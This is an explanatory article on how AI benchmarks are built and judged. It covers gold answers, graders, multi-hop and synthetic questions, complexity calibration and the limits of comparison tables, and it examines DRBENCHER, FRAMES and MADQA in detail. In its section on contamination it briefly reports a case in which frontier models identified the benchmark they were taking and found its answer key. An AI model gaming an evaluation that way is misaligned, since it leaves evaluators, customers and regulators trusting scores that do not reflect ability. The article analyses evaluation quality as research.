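# Benchmark comparison tables: what programmatic gold answers, multi-hop structure, synthetic generation and complexity calibration contribute to evaluation quality

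## Benchmarks, gold answers and what makes an evaluation good

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, with a fixed scoring method, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Companies report benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and regulators read those scores as evidence of what the model can do. Most current benchmarks test language models, which are programs that produce text in response to text. A growing number test agents, which are language models that work in several steps with tools such as a search engine, a browser or a code interpreter.

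Papers that introduce a new benchmark often include a table comparing its design with those of earlier benchmarks. One small example is enough to explain most of the terms needed to read such a table.

### From question to score

A *gold answer* is the answer that a benchmark counts as correct. For example, the gold answer to "In what year did the architect of the Sydney Opera House turn 50?" is 1968. An *item* is a question or task together with its gold answer, and the *answer key* is the set of gold answers for all the items.

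To run the evaluation, a program gives an agent the question, instructions and tools. The agent searches for the building's architect and finds Jørn Utzon, then searches for his year of birth and finds 1918. It adds 50 and responds, "Utzon turned 50 in 1968." A *grader* compares the response with the gold answer and records a pass or a fail. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at an item a *trial* and the full record of searches, tool calls and text a *transcript*. An agent that passes 310 of 500 items scores 62%.

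The grader can be a rule, a program or another language model, and each makes different errors. A rule that compares whole strings would fail the response above, because "Utzon turned 50 in 1968" is not the string "1968". That failure is fair only if the instructions asked for a bare number. A rule that looks for "1968" anywhere in the response would pass it, but would also pass "not 1968" and "1966, 1967, 1968 or 1969". A language model acting as judge can handle varied wording, but it makes errors that someone has to measure against human judgement. Simple matching is still the norm. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found exact matching in 81.3% of them and model judges in 17.1%.

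Some tasks require the agent to change something rather than give an answer, so the grader has to inspect the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent can finish by saying "Your flight has been booked", but it has succeeded only if the airline's database contains a reservation.

### How someone makes an item

The Utzon question needs two facts, and the agent cannot look up the second until it has the first. Each such step is a *hop*, and a question designed to require several hops is a *multi-hop question*, though a solver may find another way to the answer.

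Both facts are in Wikidata, a public *knowledge graph*, which is a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Sydney Opera House, architect, Jørn Utzon) and (Jørn Utzon, date of birth, 9 April 1918). A *database query* can start at the building, follow the "architect" relation to a person and then follow "date of birth" to a date. A line of code takes the year and adds 50. The result is a *programmatic gold answer*, an answer produced by running code or a query rather than written by a person or a model.

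The same procedure can produce a question about any other building with a known architect, and a language model can vary the wording. This is called *synthetic generation*. Making a thousand items this way takes little more work than making one, but a mistake in the template can affect many of them. For example, if the template ignores that some buildings have two architects, every such building produces a question with no single right answer.

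*Complexity* is a structural property of an item that a designer can count without running any model. The Opera House item requires looking up two facts and doing one addition. *Difficulty* is how often solvers of a given ability fail the item, so it can be measured only from their responses. Replacing the Opera House with an obscure municipal library would leave the complexity unchanged but probably raise the difficulty a good deal, because fewer sources mention the library's architect. Some designers assign each item a complexity level and then check that accuracy falls as the level rises, which is called *complexity calibration*.

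### Comparison tables

In a comparison table, each row is a benchmark, each column is a design feature, and each cell holds a tick or a cross. For example, *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) compares eight benchmarks on six features. A benchmark of Utzon-style questions would get ticks for multi-hop structure, programmatic gold answers and synthetic generation.

An author can fill in most of these cells without testing a single model on the benchmark, because the cells describe how someone made it. A benchmark's quality depends on what its scores show. A design feature may well improve quality, and there are usually good reasons to expect that it will, but a tick records only that the feature is present, and whether it improved quality is an empirical question.

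### What quality consists of

There is no settled standard for a good benchmark. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed four criteria, which cover a dataset's design, annotation reliability, size and handling of social bias. Agent benchmarks need a longer list because tools and environments add new ways for an evaluation to fail. Seven properties cover most of what can go wrong.

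The most basic requirement is a *correct key*. If the key wrongly gives 1969 for Utzon, every agent that works properly fails the item. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such errors affect more than the average score, because an agent that solves the item and reports high confidence will look overconfident.

*Task validity* and *outcome validity* come from Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. A task is valid if an agent can solve it if and only if the agent has the ability under test. If the Utzon item is there to test search, a model that remembers his birth year from training breaks the "only if". A search tool that is offline breaks the "if", since even a capable agent then fails. Outcome validity concerns the grader, which must report success if and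 only if the agent did in fact solve the task. The string rule that passes "not 1968" lacks it. Zhu and colleagues treat the two conditions as a chain, from ability to task success and from task success to a positive result, so that a pass is evidence of ability only when both links hold. One agent that did nothing at all passed 38% of the tasks in a set of simulated airline-service requests. (They count the checking of gold answers as part of task validity. Keeping the key separate is useful because the repair is different: one corrects an answer and leaves the task alone.)

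*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score reflects the ability a benchmark's makers claim to measure. Task validity can hold for every item while construct validity fails for the whole set. A thousand questions about architects' birthdays may each test search fairly and still be a poor sample of "research ability". Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from results on the task requires an argument. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, note that this argument is often missing, with claims about "mathematical reasoning" resting on accuracy at answering maths problems.

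A benchmark can have one of these properties and lack another, as a small change to the running example makes plain:

> Question: An architect was born in 1918. In what year did he turn 50?
>
> Gold answer: 1968 (the output of a program)

A thousand items like this would have a perfect answer key, but a high score on them would not show that an agent can find or combine facts. Conversely, if the questions require real research but one in ten gold answers is wrong, a flawless agent scores 90%.

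### Separating systems, repeating runs and keeping answers secret

A benchmark must also distinguish better systems from worse ones. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 88% on 1,000 items. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce, is about 1.4 points, so the 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 items, the standard error falls to about 0.4 points, and the same gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

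A benchmark is *saturated* when the leading models score close together, near the highest score reached so far. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by its standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to that error. To keep very large test sets from dominating, the calculation replaces the number of items with its square root, so models need a larger gap to count as separated. The example with 1,000 items scores about 0.94. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more.

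How well a benchmark separates systems depends on which systems are compared. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark^2*, measured this with 11 openly available models of widely different sizes. On their discriminability measure, the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 scored 0.16 and AIME 2024, from a school competition, scored 0.74. Part of that gap comes from the formula, which divides the spread of scores by their average and so favours harder tests. AIME 2024 is also usually run as 30 problems, so each question is worth more than 3 percentage points. It can therefore distinguish a weak model from a strong one but still be unreliable for comparing two strong ones.

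Agents also give different results when they repeat the same task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of model and software ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which the agent must fix a reported fault in real software. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results still varied when the models' sampling temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. A published gain of 2 or 3 points may therefore be noise if each system was run only once. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

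Averages also hide how much an agent's results vary between attempts at the same task. One of the agents in the SWE-bench experiment solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five. A programmer who can discard bad attempts cares about the 52.9%, while a company that lets the agent act alone cares about the 15.5%. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the practical reason for reporting more than the average: an agent's owner can work around failures if they always occur on the same tasks, but not if they occur on different tasks each time, even at the same overall rate.

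Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by running each task five times, taking the success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, while a task with a success rate of 80% contributes only 0.36. Consistency has little to do with accuracy on the leaderboard on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, a set of questions that need browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The most accurate agent, at 79.2%, and the least accurate, at 12.9%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84, because the least accurate agent fails most tasks on every run. Some of the variation between runs comes from the agents and would appear on any benchmark, but it still limits what a single score can show.

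The last property is resistance to *contamination*, which occurs when a model has seen the items or their answers in training, or can find them during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends keeping questions or answers private and turning off internet access unless the task needs it, as a test of web search does. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which frontier models identified the benchmark they were taking and found the answer key.

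Generating new items for each evaluation is the obvious remedy, but the advice on this conflicts somewhat. Rabanser and colleagues want benchmarks that generate and vary their items. Zhu and colleagues want the test environment frozen on release so that others can repeat the evaluation exactly, and they advise against relying on websites that change. A designer can follow both recommendations by drawing fresh questions from a fixed copy of the data, but must choose between them when the questions are about the live web. Utzon's birth year will stay the same, but a gold answer that depends on the population of Sydney will go out of date.

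### Evidence that a feature improves quality

The early evidence is a reason for caution about using the ticks in a comparison table to predict these properties, although they may do so in some cases. Lee and colleagues computed every gold answer with code, yet human annotators judged only 76% of the question-and-answer pairs valid. Code guarantees correct arithmetic, but the stored facts may still be out of date, or the question may have more than one reading.

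Across their 60 benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues found no reliable link between lower saturation and keeping the test set private, asking for open-ended answers or avoiding templates. They did find a reliable link between saturation and both a benchmark's age and its number of items. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. Fully synthetic ones also seemed to resist it, but were too new to judge.

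Only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more items mean a smaller standard error. With 10,000 items instead of 1,000, the index for the example of 90% against 88% drops from 0.94 to about 0.82 with no change in the models. The comparison of 14 templated benchmarks with 46 others is more reliable, though the sample is still small. Saturation is also only one of the seven properties, and a template that doesn't affect it could still narrow the questions until the score no longer reflects the ability named in the benchmark's title.

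## What authors' comparison tables and independent reviews record

Lee and colleagues built DRBENCHER, a program that generates questions from a knowledge graph. To answer one, an agent has to work out which person, place or thing the question describes, look up some of its properties and do a calculation. Their comparison table sets DRBENCHER beside seven earlier benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Multi-hop | Hybrid | Programmatic gold answer | Synthetic | Knowledge graph | Complexity calibration |
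|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| MATH | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| MuSiQue | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| LC-QuAD | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| GAIA | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| AutoBencher | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| BrowseComp | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| DRBENCHER | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions about Wikipedia articles, MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and LC-QuAD contains questions that a database query can answer. BrowseComp and GAIA test agents that use tools. AutoBencher uses language models to write new test questions. A tick in the "hybrid" column means every question needs both retrieval and computation. A tick in the knowledge-graph column means the benchmark's makers verified the facts in each question's clues against a knowledge graph and Wikipedia.

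In the comparison table, DRBENCHER has a tick in all six columns. The other seven benchmarks have eight ticks in total, out of a possible 42, and in two columns only DRBENCHER has a tick.

*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar table for FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. The table compares FRAMES with 11 other datasets on five features: factuality, retrieval, reasoning, multi-hop or multi-step structure, and temporal disambiguation, which means wording a question so that its answer does not change with time. FRAMES has ticks for all five features, and no other dataset has more than three.

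### Who chooses the columns

Full rows like these are to be expected, because researchers usually design a benchmark around features they think earlier ones lack, then use those features as the table's columns. This is not dishonest, since the table explains why the new benchmark exists. But a full row is weak evidence of quality, because the people who filled it in also chose the columns. Lee and colleagues' table, for example, has no column for the share of items that human annotators judged valid, which was 76% for DRBENCHER.

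Authors disagree about which features are advantages. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, and its comparison table has a column for human annotation. A hand-written question therefore counts in a benchmark's favour in MADQA's table and against it in DRBENCHER's "synthetic" column. MADQA's makers worry that questions from a language model may favour similar models, and that the generating model shapes the mix of question types even when people check its work. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, want fresh questions on demand to guard against contamination. Krishna and colleagues tried generating questions with a language model, found invented content in more than 30% of them and hired human annotators instead, but their table has no column for how the questions were written.

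### Marks that depend on a definition

Several marks in DRBENCHER's table look wrong at first, and whether they are depends on what the column heading means.

LC-QuAD is the clearest case. In the text of their paper, Lee and colleagues write that it generates questions by sampling templates in SPARQL, a language for querying knowledge graphs. That sounds like synthetic generation, yet LC-QuAD has a cross in the synthetic column. The cross is defensible if "synthetic" excludes questions that people later reworded, as they did for LC-QuAD. Its cross for programmatic gold answers is harder to defend. Every LC-QuAD question comes with a database query, and running the query produces the answer. One could reply that the benchmark tests whether a system can write the query, so the query is the real gold output. Even so, a reader who wants to know whether code produced the answers would get the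 wrong impression. (Whether those answers are correct is a separate matter, which needs an audit.)

LC-QuAD's tick for the knowledge graph has the opposite problem. Its makers started from a knowledge graph, but the column's definition requires them to have verified clues against both a knowledge graph and Wikipedia. Lee and colleagues present the Wikipedia check as something that sets DRBENCHER apart from LC-QuAD and similar datasets, so the tick seems to follow a looser definition than the one printed under the table.

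MATH has a tick in the column for programmatic gold answers. Its problems come from school mathematics competitions, where the people who set a problem normally supply the answer. A program can check a response against that answer, but this is different from computing the answer. Lee and colleagues describe DRBENCHER's answers as both computed and checkable by code. The tick for MATH is probably wrong if the column is about computing answers. If it is about checking them, many other benchmarks should have a tick too, since Bean and colleagues found exact matching in most of the benchmarks they reviewed.

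MuSiQue builds its multi-hop questions by joining single-hop ones, and people wrote the final wording, so its cross for synthetic generation is reasonable. Its cross for complexity calibration is less clear. This method sets how many hops each question should take, which is a measure of complexity that needs no model. The cross is fair only if calibration also requires checking that accuracy falls as the number of hops rises.

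GAIA has the same cross, although it sorts its questions into three levels, based loosely on how many steps and tools a person needs, and agents generally do worse on the higher levels. DRBENCHER measures complexity more exactly, by adding the number of entities an agent must identify to the number of properties it must look up. Two people should arrive at the same count, whereas the number of steps depends on who is solving the problem. That is a good reason to prefer DRBENCHER's measure, but a reader could easily take the cross to mean that GAIA has no levels.

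The multi-hop column is the most stable of the six. HotpotQA and MuSiQue have ticks in both DRBENCHER's table and FRAMES's, although only experiments can show how many of their questions need every hop. The criterion still varies between the tables. The FRAMES column covers "multi-hop or multi-step" questions, so GSM8K gets a tick, while MATH, whose problems are harder than GSM8K's, gets a cross in DRBENCHER's table.

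The two papers disagree about whether HotpotQA and MuSiQue test retrieval. Krishna and colleagues mark both with a cross for retrieval, while Lee and colleagues describe both as tests of multi-hop retrieval over Wikipedia. They may have different set-ups in mind. A system given a short list of passages that includes the right ones has little to retrieve, but if it has to search all of Wikipedia, retrieval is a large part of the task. The same questions can be used in either set-up, so a single mark per dataset cannot be right for both.

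### How much of the benchmark has the feature

A tick doesn't show how many items have a feature. Lee and colleagues write that FRAMES, GAIA and BrowseComp test retrieval but not computation. But annotators labelled about 20% of FRAMES questions as numerical reasoning, including one that asks how many times faster a certain bird is than the fastest human. FRAMES would still fail DRBENCHER's condition that every question must need both skills, but it would pass if the column required only some questions to need both.

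The multi-hop label covers an even wider range. Every FRAMES question should need at least two articles, with about 36% needing two, 35% three and 16% four. In MADQA only 17.3% of questions are multi-hop, with 8.3% drawing on several pages of one document and 9.0% on several documents. A comparison table could mark both benchmarks as multi-hop. Borchmann (2026) gives MADQA's multi-hop share as 20% in *How Agents and Humans Reason Over Document Collections*, the slides for a conference talk on the benchmark. That figure was the target in the annotators' instructions.

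A tick may also stand for a feature that the designers intended but nobody tested. FRAMES has one for retrieval, but the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of its questions correctly with no documents, and 72.9% when given every article the annotators had used. The documents helped, but the model could answer a large minority of the questions without them, presumably because it had learned the facts in training. These scores, which Krishna and colleagues report as baselines, are more informative about retrieval than the tick.

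### Scoring benchmarks from outside

Reviewers who aren't comparing their own benchmark can choose the columns more neutrally. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria drawn from published research and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, users and researchers. Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), and eight test other kinds of AI system. At least two authors scored each benchmark separately and then agreed on a result. A benchmark received 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it and 0 otherwise. An average of 10 or more counted as reasonably good.

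The average score was 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and only 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and accessible data. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had a script for only some of those results. Fourteen were published with neither repeated evaluations nor any report of statistical uncertainty. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, scored 11.0. Developers announcing new models often reported results on both without mentioning the difference in benchmark quality.

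Most of these criteria concern what a benchmark's developers have documented, published or explained. For example, developers earn points for explaining how their benchmark differs from related ones, which they can do with a comparison table. All the criteria have equal weight, so naming a contact person counts as much as defining the ability under test. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could raise a score by meeting the easy criteria first, though they think this would still improve the benchmark. They left out construct validity because judging it would take detailed work by experts in each field. They also left out the choice between fixed and changing test sets, because the right choice depends on the benchmark's purpose. A high score is therefore good evidence that other people can run and understand a benchmark, but much weaker evidence that it measures what its developers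 say it does.

Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model then screened out papers that plainly did not fit, leaving 522, and experts read these and kept 445. For each remaining paper, one of 29 experts answered a standard set of questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on the results. The team had 46 papers reviewed twice to test how consistent the answers were. Average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because agreement was only moderate, the review's percentages are best read as approximate, especially where a question called for judgement.

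According to the reviewers, 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on items that were easily available. Bean and colleagues use AIME to illustrate the problem with relying on such items. The exam does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will do with larger numbers.

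The word "synthetic" is hard to apply consistently, even in a careful review. Bean and colleagues report that 31.2% of benchmarks included items generated by language models, but elsewhere they write that 47.5% generated synthetic examples to increase their size. The larger figure presumably includes benchmarks that used templates and other programs, but the difference shows how much a single column for synthetic generation could depend on who fills it in.

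The review ends with eight recommendations. Developers should define the ability being tested, separate it from other skills, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors and justify the claim to validity. Two of these mention synthetic generation. Generated tasks can protect a benchmark from contamination, but they may also make its items less representative. Multi-hop structure is not on the list. It could help or hinder efforts to separate the tested ability from other skills, depending on whether combining facts is the ability under test. If a benchmark is meant to test arithmetic, a difficult search for the numbers adds failures unrelated to arithmetic. Bean and colleagues make a similar point about GSM8K, where a model can fail because it misreads the problem, and they suggest measuring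 how much each skill contributes.

### What people choosing a model want to know

Comparison tables show researchers how a benchmark differs from existing ones. People who choose a model for a product or advise a government often need other information. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The interviews took place in September 2024 and were planned to last 45 to 60 minutes each. The team found participants partly through its own contacts and their recommendations, so the sample shows the range of views better than how common each one is.

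Everyone used benchmarks to compare models. A sharp drop in score could stop a model from going further, but a high score did not guarantee a release. In research, beating the previous best could be enough, and one team leader said that a paper whose method failed to do so would not get published. People working on products and policy wanted to know whether a model was good enough for a particular use, and most found public benchmarks inadequate for that. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging who is healthier.

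Some of these participants built their own tests, and others had people try the model directly. They most valued benchmarks that were closely connected to the eventual use. A developer of speech-recognition models was satisfied with the public benchmarks because they measure the share of words a system gets wrong, which is very nearly what its users care about, but a researcher in medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores did not predict performance in the clinic well. The six columns in DRBENCHER's table and the five in FRAMES's would not help with this problem, since they do not record whose work the questions resemble or what conclusions a given score supports.

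One software developer who found "things that are totally wrong" in MMLU recommended reading a benchmark's questions. BetterBench ranked MMLU last, but it used criteria such as code and documentation, which can be excellent even when a benchmark contains wrong answers.

### Longer records

Several groups have designed standard forms that describe a benchmark in much more detail than a row of ticks. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) proposes one with fields for a benchmark's purpose, intended users, data, scoring method and quality checks. It also includes known limitations and out-of-scope uses, meaning uses or interpretations that would misrepresent the benchmark. The card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, notes that it covers only certain kinds of bias and is limited to US English. Comparison tables rarely have room for such information, which many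 of the people interviewed lacked.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses 27 questions and covers the source of the answers in more detail. It separates human annotation, labels inherited from an older dataset, program-generated answers, model-generated answers, and tests that run the system's output to see whether it works. It also lists a likely weakness of each. For instance, a program's answers are perfectly consistent but may oversimplify the problem. This is a clear improvement on a single column for programmatic gold answers.

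Finer categories do not remove the ambiguity. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the example factsheet describes the reference outputs as programmatically generated unit tests (short programs that check whether a piece of code works). According to the same factsheet, experienced programmers wrote the problems by hand, and the evaluation works by running the tests. The category for tests that run the output seems to fit better. MATH's tick is similarly ambiguous, because a program that checks answers is easily confused with one that produces them.

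The example factsheets are most useful where they contain numbers. The factsheet for ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures, includes an estimate that 5% of the labels are wrong. The factsheet for MT-Bench, which uses a language model to judge conversations, lists the judge's agreement with human preferences as 80%. Both figures help a reader decide how much to trust a score, but they were available only because someone had already measured them.

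Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Benchmark Card*, describe a system that fills in BenchmarkCards automatically. It collects information from papers and online repositories, has a language model write the card, then splits the card into small statements and checks each one against the sources. They point out that a card can pass this check and still mislead. For example, if a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish with a few questions about Portuguese, a card that lists its language as Portuguese doesn't contradict the sources, but it omits the two main languages. A tick in a comparison table can mislead in the same way, such as when a benchmark is marked "multi-hop" but only a sixth of its questions are.

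*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) links descriptions of benchmarks to the results that people report on them. A score listed under "MATH", for example, may come from MATH-500, a smaller selection of its problems, so the system records which version, part and scoring rule produced the number. It was applied to 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The median benchmark had only 10.7% of the expected information. The collection process may account for part of that gap, since only 211 benchmarks had a matching BenchmarkCard to draw on, and the original papers may contain more. That explanation is less convincing for the missing details about individual results. When results were grouped by model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the evaluation.

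*Evaluation Cards* also has a table comparing its documentation scheme with 15 others across six columns, and only its own scheme has an entry in every column. The table defines its columns and distinguishes a scheme's main purpose from partial coverage, which makes it more useful than a plain grid of ticks and crosses. But as the paper acknowledges, its completeness score, like a tick, measures only whether a field has been filled in. A careless validity check therefore scores the same as a thorough one.

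### Reporting a measurement

The MADQA paper separates the properties that its annotation procedure enforced from those that were only goals. Every answer had to appear in the documents, for example, and annotators had to list the smallest set of pages needed to reach it. Multi-hop structure, the need for several searches and the need to read visual material were goals, so the paper measures how far the benchmark met them.

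One concern was that an agent might find the right page simply by searching for words from the question. Single words from a question typically returned about 4,000 of the collection's 18,619 pages, and two-word phrases returned about 24, of which only 2.6% were relevant. Three-word phrases returned about one page but found only 51% of the relevant pages. The makers conclude that the benchmark requires more than matching words. That is reasonable for the benchmark as a whole, but finding half of the relevant pages is a fairly good result for such a crude method, so some questions may be easier to search for than the conclusion suggests.

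They also tested six leading models on the questions without the documents. The models answered between 9.1% and 15.2% correctly, averaging 11.2%. About 3 percentage points came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, and the makers attribute the other 8 to knowledge from training. FRAMES's 40.8% comes from the same kind of test, but the models and questions are too different for a direct comparison. The makers also classified the questions and found that 42% could be answered from running text, while the other 58% benefited from understanding layout, tables or images.

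The makers also checked the answer key and the grader. According to Borchmann's slides, people given the right pages answered 99.4% of the test questions correctly, which is strong evidence that the questions are answerable and the key is mostly right. The figure may be slightly high, because the makers had already used wrong answers from people and models to find and repair faulty items. They replaced fewer than 1% of the gold answers and extended fewer than 5%. They first graded responses by how closely the text matched the gold answer, but human reviewers judged 35% of the responses scored zero to be correct, so the makers switched to a language model as judge. Excluding exact matches, where agreement is automatic, the judge's agreement with people was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

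These checks still only describe the benchmark. Showing whether a feature helps requires comparing results with and without it. MADQA's results allow a rough comparison of this kind for difficulty. With a keyword search engine, people answered 82.2% of all the questions correctly, 79.6% of those that needed several pages of one document and 72.0% of those that needed several documents. Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same search engine, scored 80.6%, 66.8% and 82.0%. Both multi-hop groups would fall under the same tick in a comparison table, but people scored lowest on the questions that crossed documents and the model scored lowest on those that crossed pages. The margins of error on these smaller groups are 3 to 4 points, and the questions may also differ in topic and layout.

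## A benchmark built to satisfy every column: DRBENCHER

DRBENCHER has a tick in every column of its own comparison table, so its results give some idea of what the six features achieve together. Lee and colleagues published the pipeline's settings, the faults their annotators found and the scores at each level of complexity, and readers can use these data to check several of the ticks.

### How the pipeline makes a question

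The paper's running example is Mount Fuji. The finished question describes the mountain without naming it and asks for the atmospheric pressure at its summit.

The program first queries Wikidata for entities of a chosen type, here mountains, that have numerical properties such as height. For geographical topics it accepts only entities with at least 20 links to Wikipedia's language editions and related sites, which excludes the most obscure ones. DRBENCHER also covers biochemistry, finance, history and security, for which the program starts from other lists, such as company tickers or software vulnerability identifiers, and finds the matching Wikidata entries.

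For each entity, the program collects up to 20 chains of two linked facts. One chain for Mount Fuji might lead from the mountain to the national park around it, and then to 1936, the year the park was created. The program also fetches the number needed for the calculation, in this case the mountain's height of 3,776 metres.

It then picks a formula that suits the data. A city with a known population and area can have a question about population density, while a mountain's height fits the formula for air pressure:

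P = P₀ e^(−Mgh/RT)

Here P₀ is the pressure at sea level, h the height, T the temperature, M the molar mass of air, g the acceleration due to gravity and R the gas constant. With standard values and a temperature of 15 °C, the formula gives a pressure of about 64.8 kilopascals at the summit of Mount Fuji, a little under two-thirds of the pressure at sea level. The program runs the formula as code and stores the result as the gold answer before there is a question.

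Running code prevents arithmetic errors, but someone still has to choose the formula. This one assumes that air temperature is the same at every height. Another common formula lets the temperature fall with height and gives about 63.5 kilopascals, roughly 2% less. Lee and colleagues accept models' answers within 2% of the gold answer, so a solver could be marked wrong just for using the other formula. The question has to state its assumptions for the gold answer to be the only right one.

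Lee and colleagues then use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write the clues. They prompt it for one fact per chain, preferably a specific one. The program checks that each fact appears in the chain and that the relevant Wikipedia article supports it. It drops the candidate unless at least three facts, each from a different chain, pass. The model then combines the clues and the calculation into a question. For Mount Fuji, the question might describe a volcano that began its last eruption in 1707, joined the World Heritage list in 2013 and lies in a national park created in 1936.

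The program then reruns the code to confirm the answer, checks that neither the entity's name nor the answer appears in the question, and discards questions it flags as ambiguous. A computer can do the first two checks reliably, but ambiguity is much harder to detect because a clue is unique only if no other entity fits it.

The difficulty filter follows. gpt-oss-120b tries each remaining question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, a Python interpreter and specialist tools. If at least half of the attempts in either round come within 5% of the gold answer, the program discards the question as too easy. (Mount Fuji is so well known that its question would need fairly obscure clues to survive.)

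Finally, the program removes near-duplicates. It turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, marks pairs that are too close together, and repeatedly deletes the question that appears in the most marked pairs. This left 354 questions.

Lee and colleagues report that DRBENCHER's questions are more varied in meaning than those of three manually constructed benchmarks, BrowseComp-Plus, MATH-500 and GPQA. On one measure, the average dissimilarity between questions was 0.548, against 0.498 for BrowseComp-Plus and 0.446 for GPQA. The comparison favours DRBENCHER somewhat, since its makers had already deleted near-duplicates and spread the questions over five unrelated fields. Its wording is the most repetitive of the four, scoring 0.384 on a measure of shared phrases (lower is more varied), while the others scored 0.25 or less.

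### Scoring complexity by hand

The tick for complexity calibration rests on the *Compositional Complexity Index*, or CCI:

CCI = E + P

E is the number of entities the agent must identify, and P is the number of properties it must look up.

One of the paper's examples asks about the drift of a pendulum, with the Zugspitze, Germany's highest mountain, as the unnamed entity. A solver has to identify one mountain and look up one property, its height of 2,962 metres, so E = 1, P = 1 and the CCI is 2. Another asks for the population density of Los Ángeles, a city in Chile. The solver has to identify one city and look up two properties, its population and its area, so E = 1, P = 2 and the CCI is 3.

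How to calculate the CCI is less clear for questions that compare two entities. The definition counts "distinct" types of property, so a question about the heights of two mountains would seem to have P = 1 and a CCI of 3. But in the published results every question with two entities has a CCI of at least 4, which suggests that each lookup counts separately.

In practice, the index sorts the 268 questions that passed human review into three groups: 137 involve one entity and one property, 54 involve one entity and two properties, and 77 involve two or more entities. All but three of those 77 have a CCI of 4.

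The index doesn't account for the obscurity of the clues, the length of the calculation, or how precisely the solver must know each value. A single division counts the same as a great-circle distance. An error of 150 metres in Mount Fuji's height still gives a pressure within 2% of the correct value, but a population figure that is 3% too high gives the wrong density.

### What the annotators found

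Seven annotators reviewed the 354 questions. Each could see the question, the gold answer, the chain of facts, the code and the supporting Wikipedia articles. They judged whether the clues led to the right entity and whether the question was clear and free of false descriptions. After adjudication, 268 questions (76%) were valid. The other 86 had all passed the programmatic checks and the difficulty filter before the review.

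Stale or incorrect data caused 30 of the errors, and 22 of those were in finance, where companies publish new figures every quarter. Another 24 questions were ambiguous, usually because the clues fitted more than one entity, and 9 had the wrong entity.

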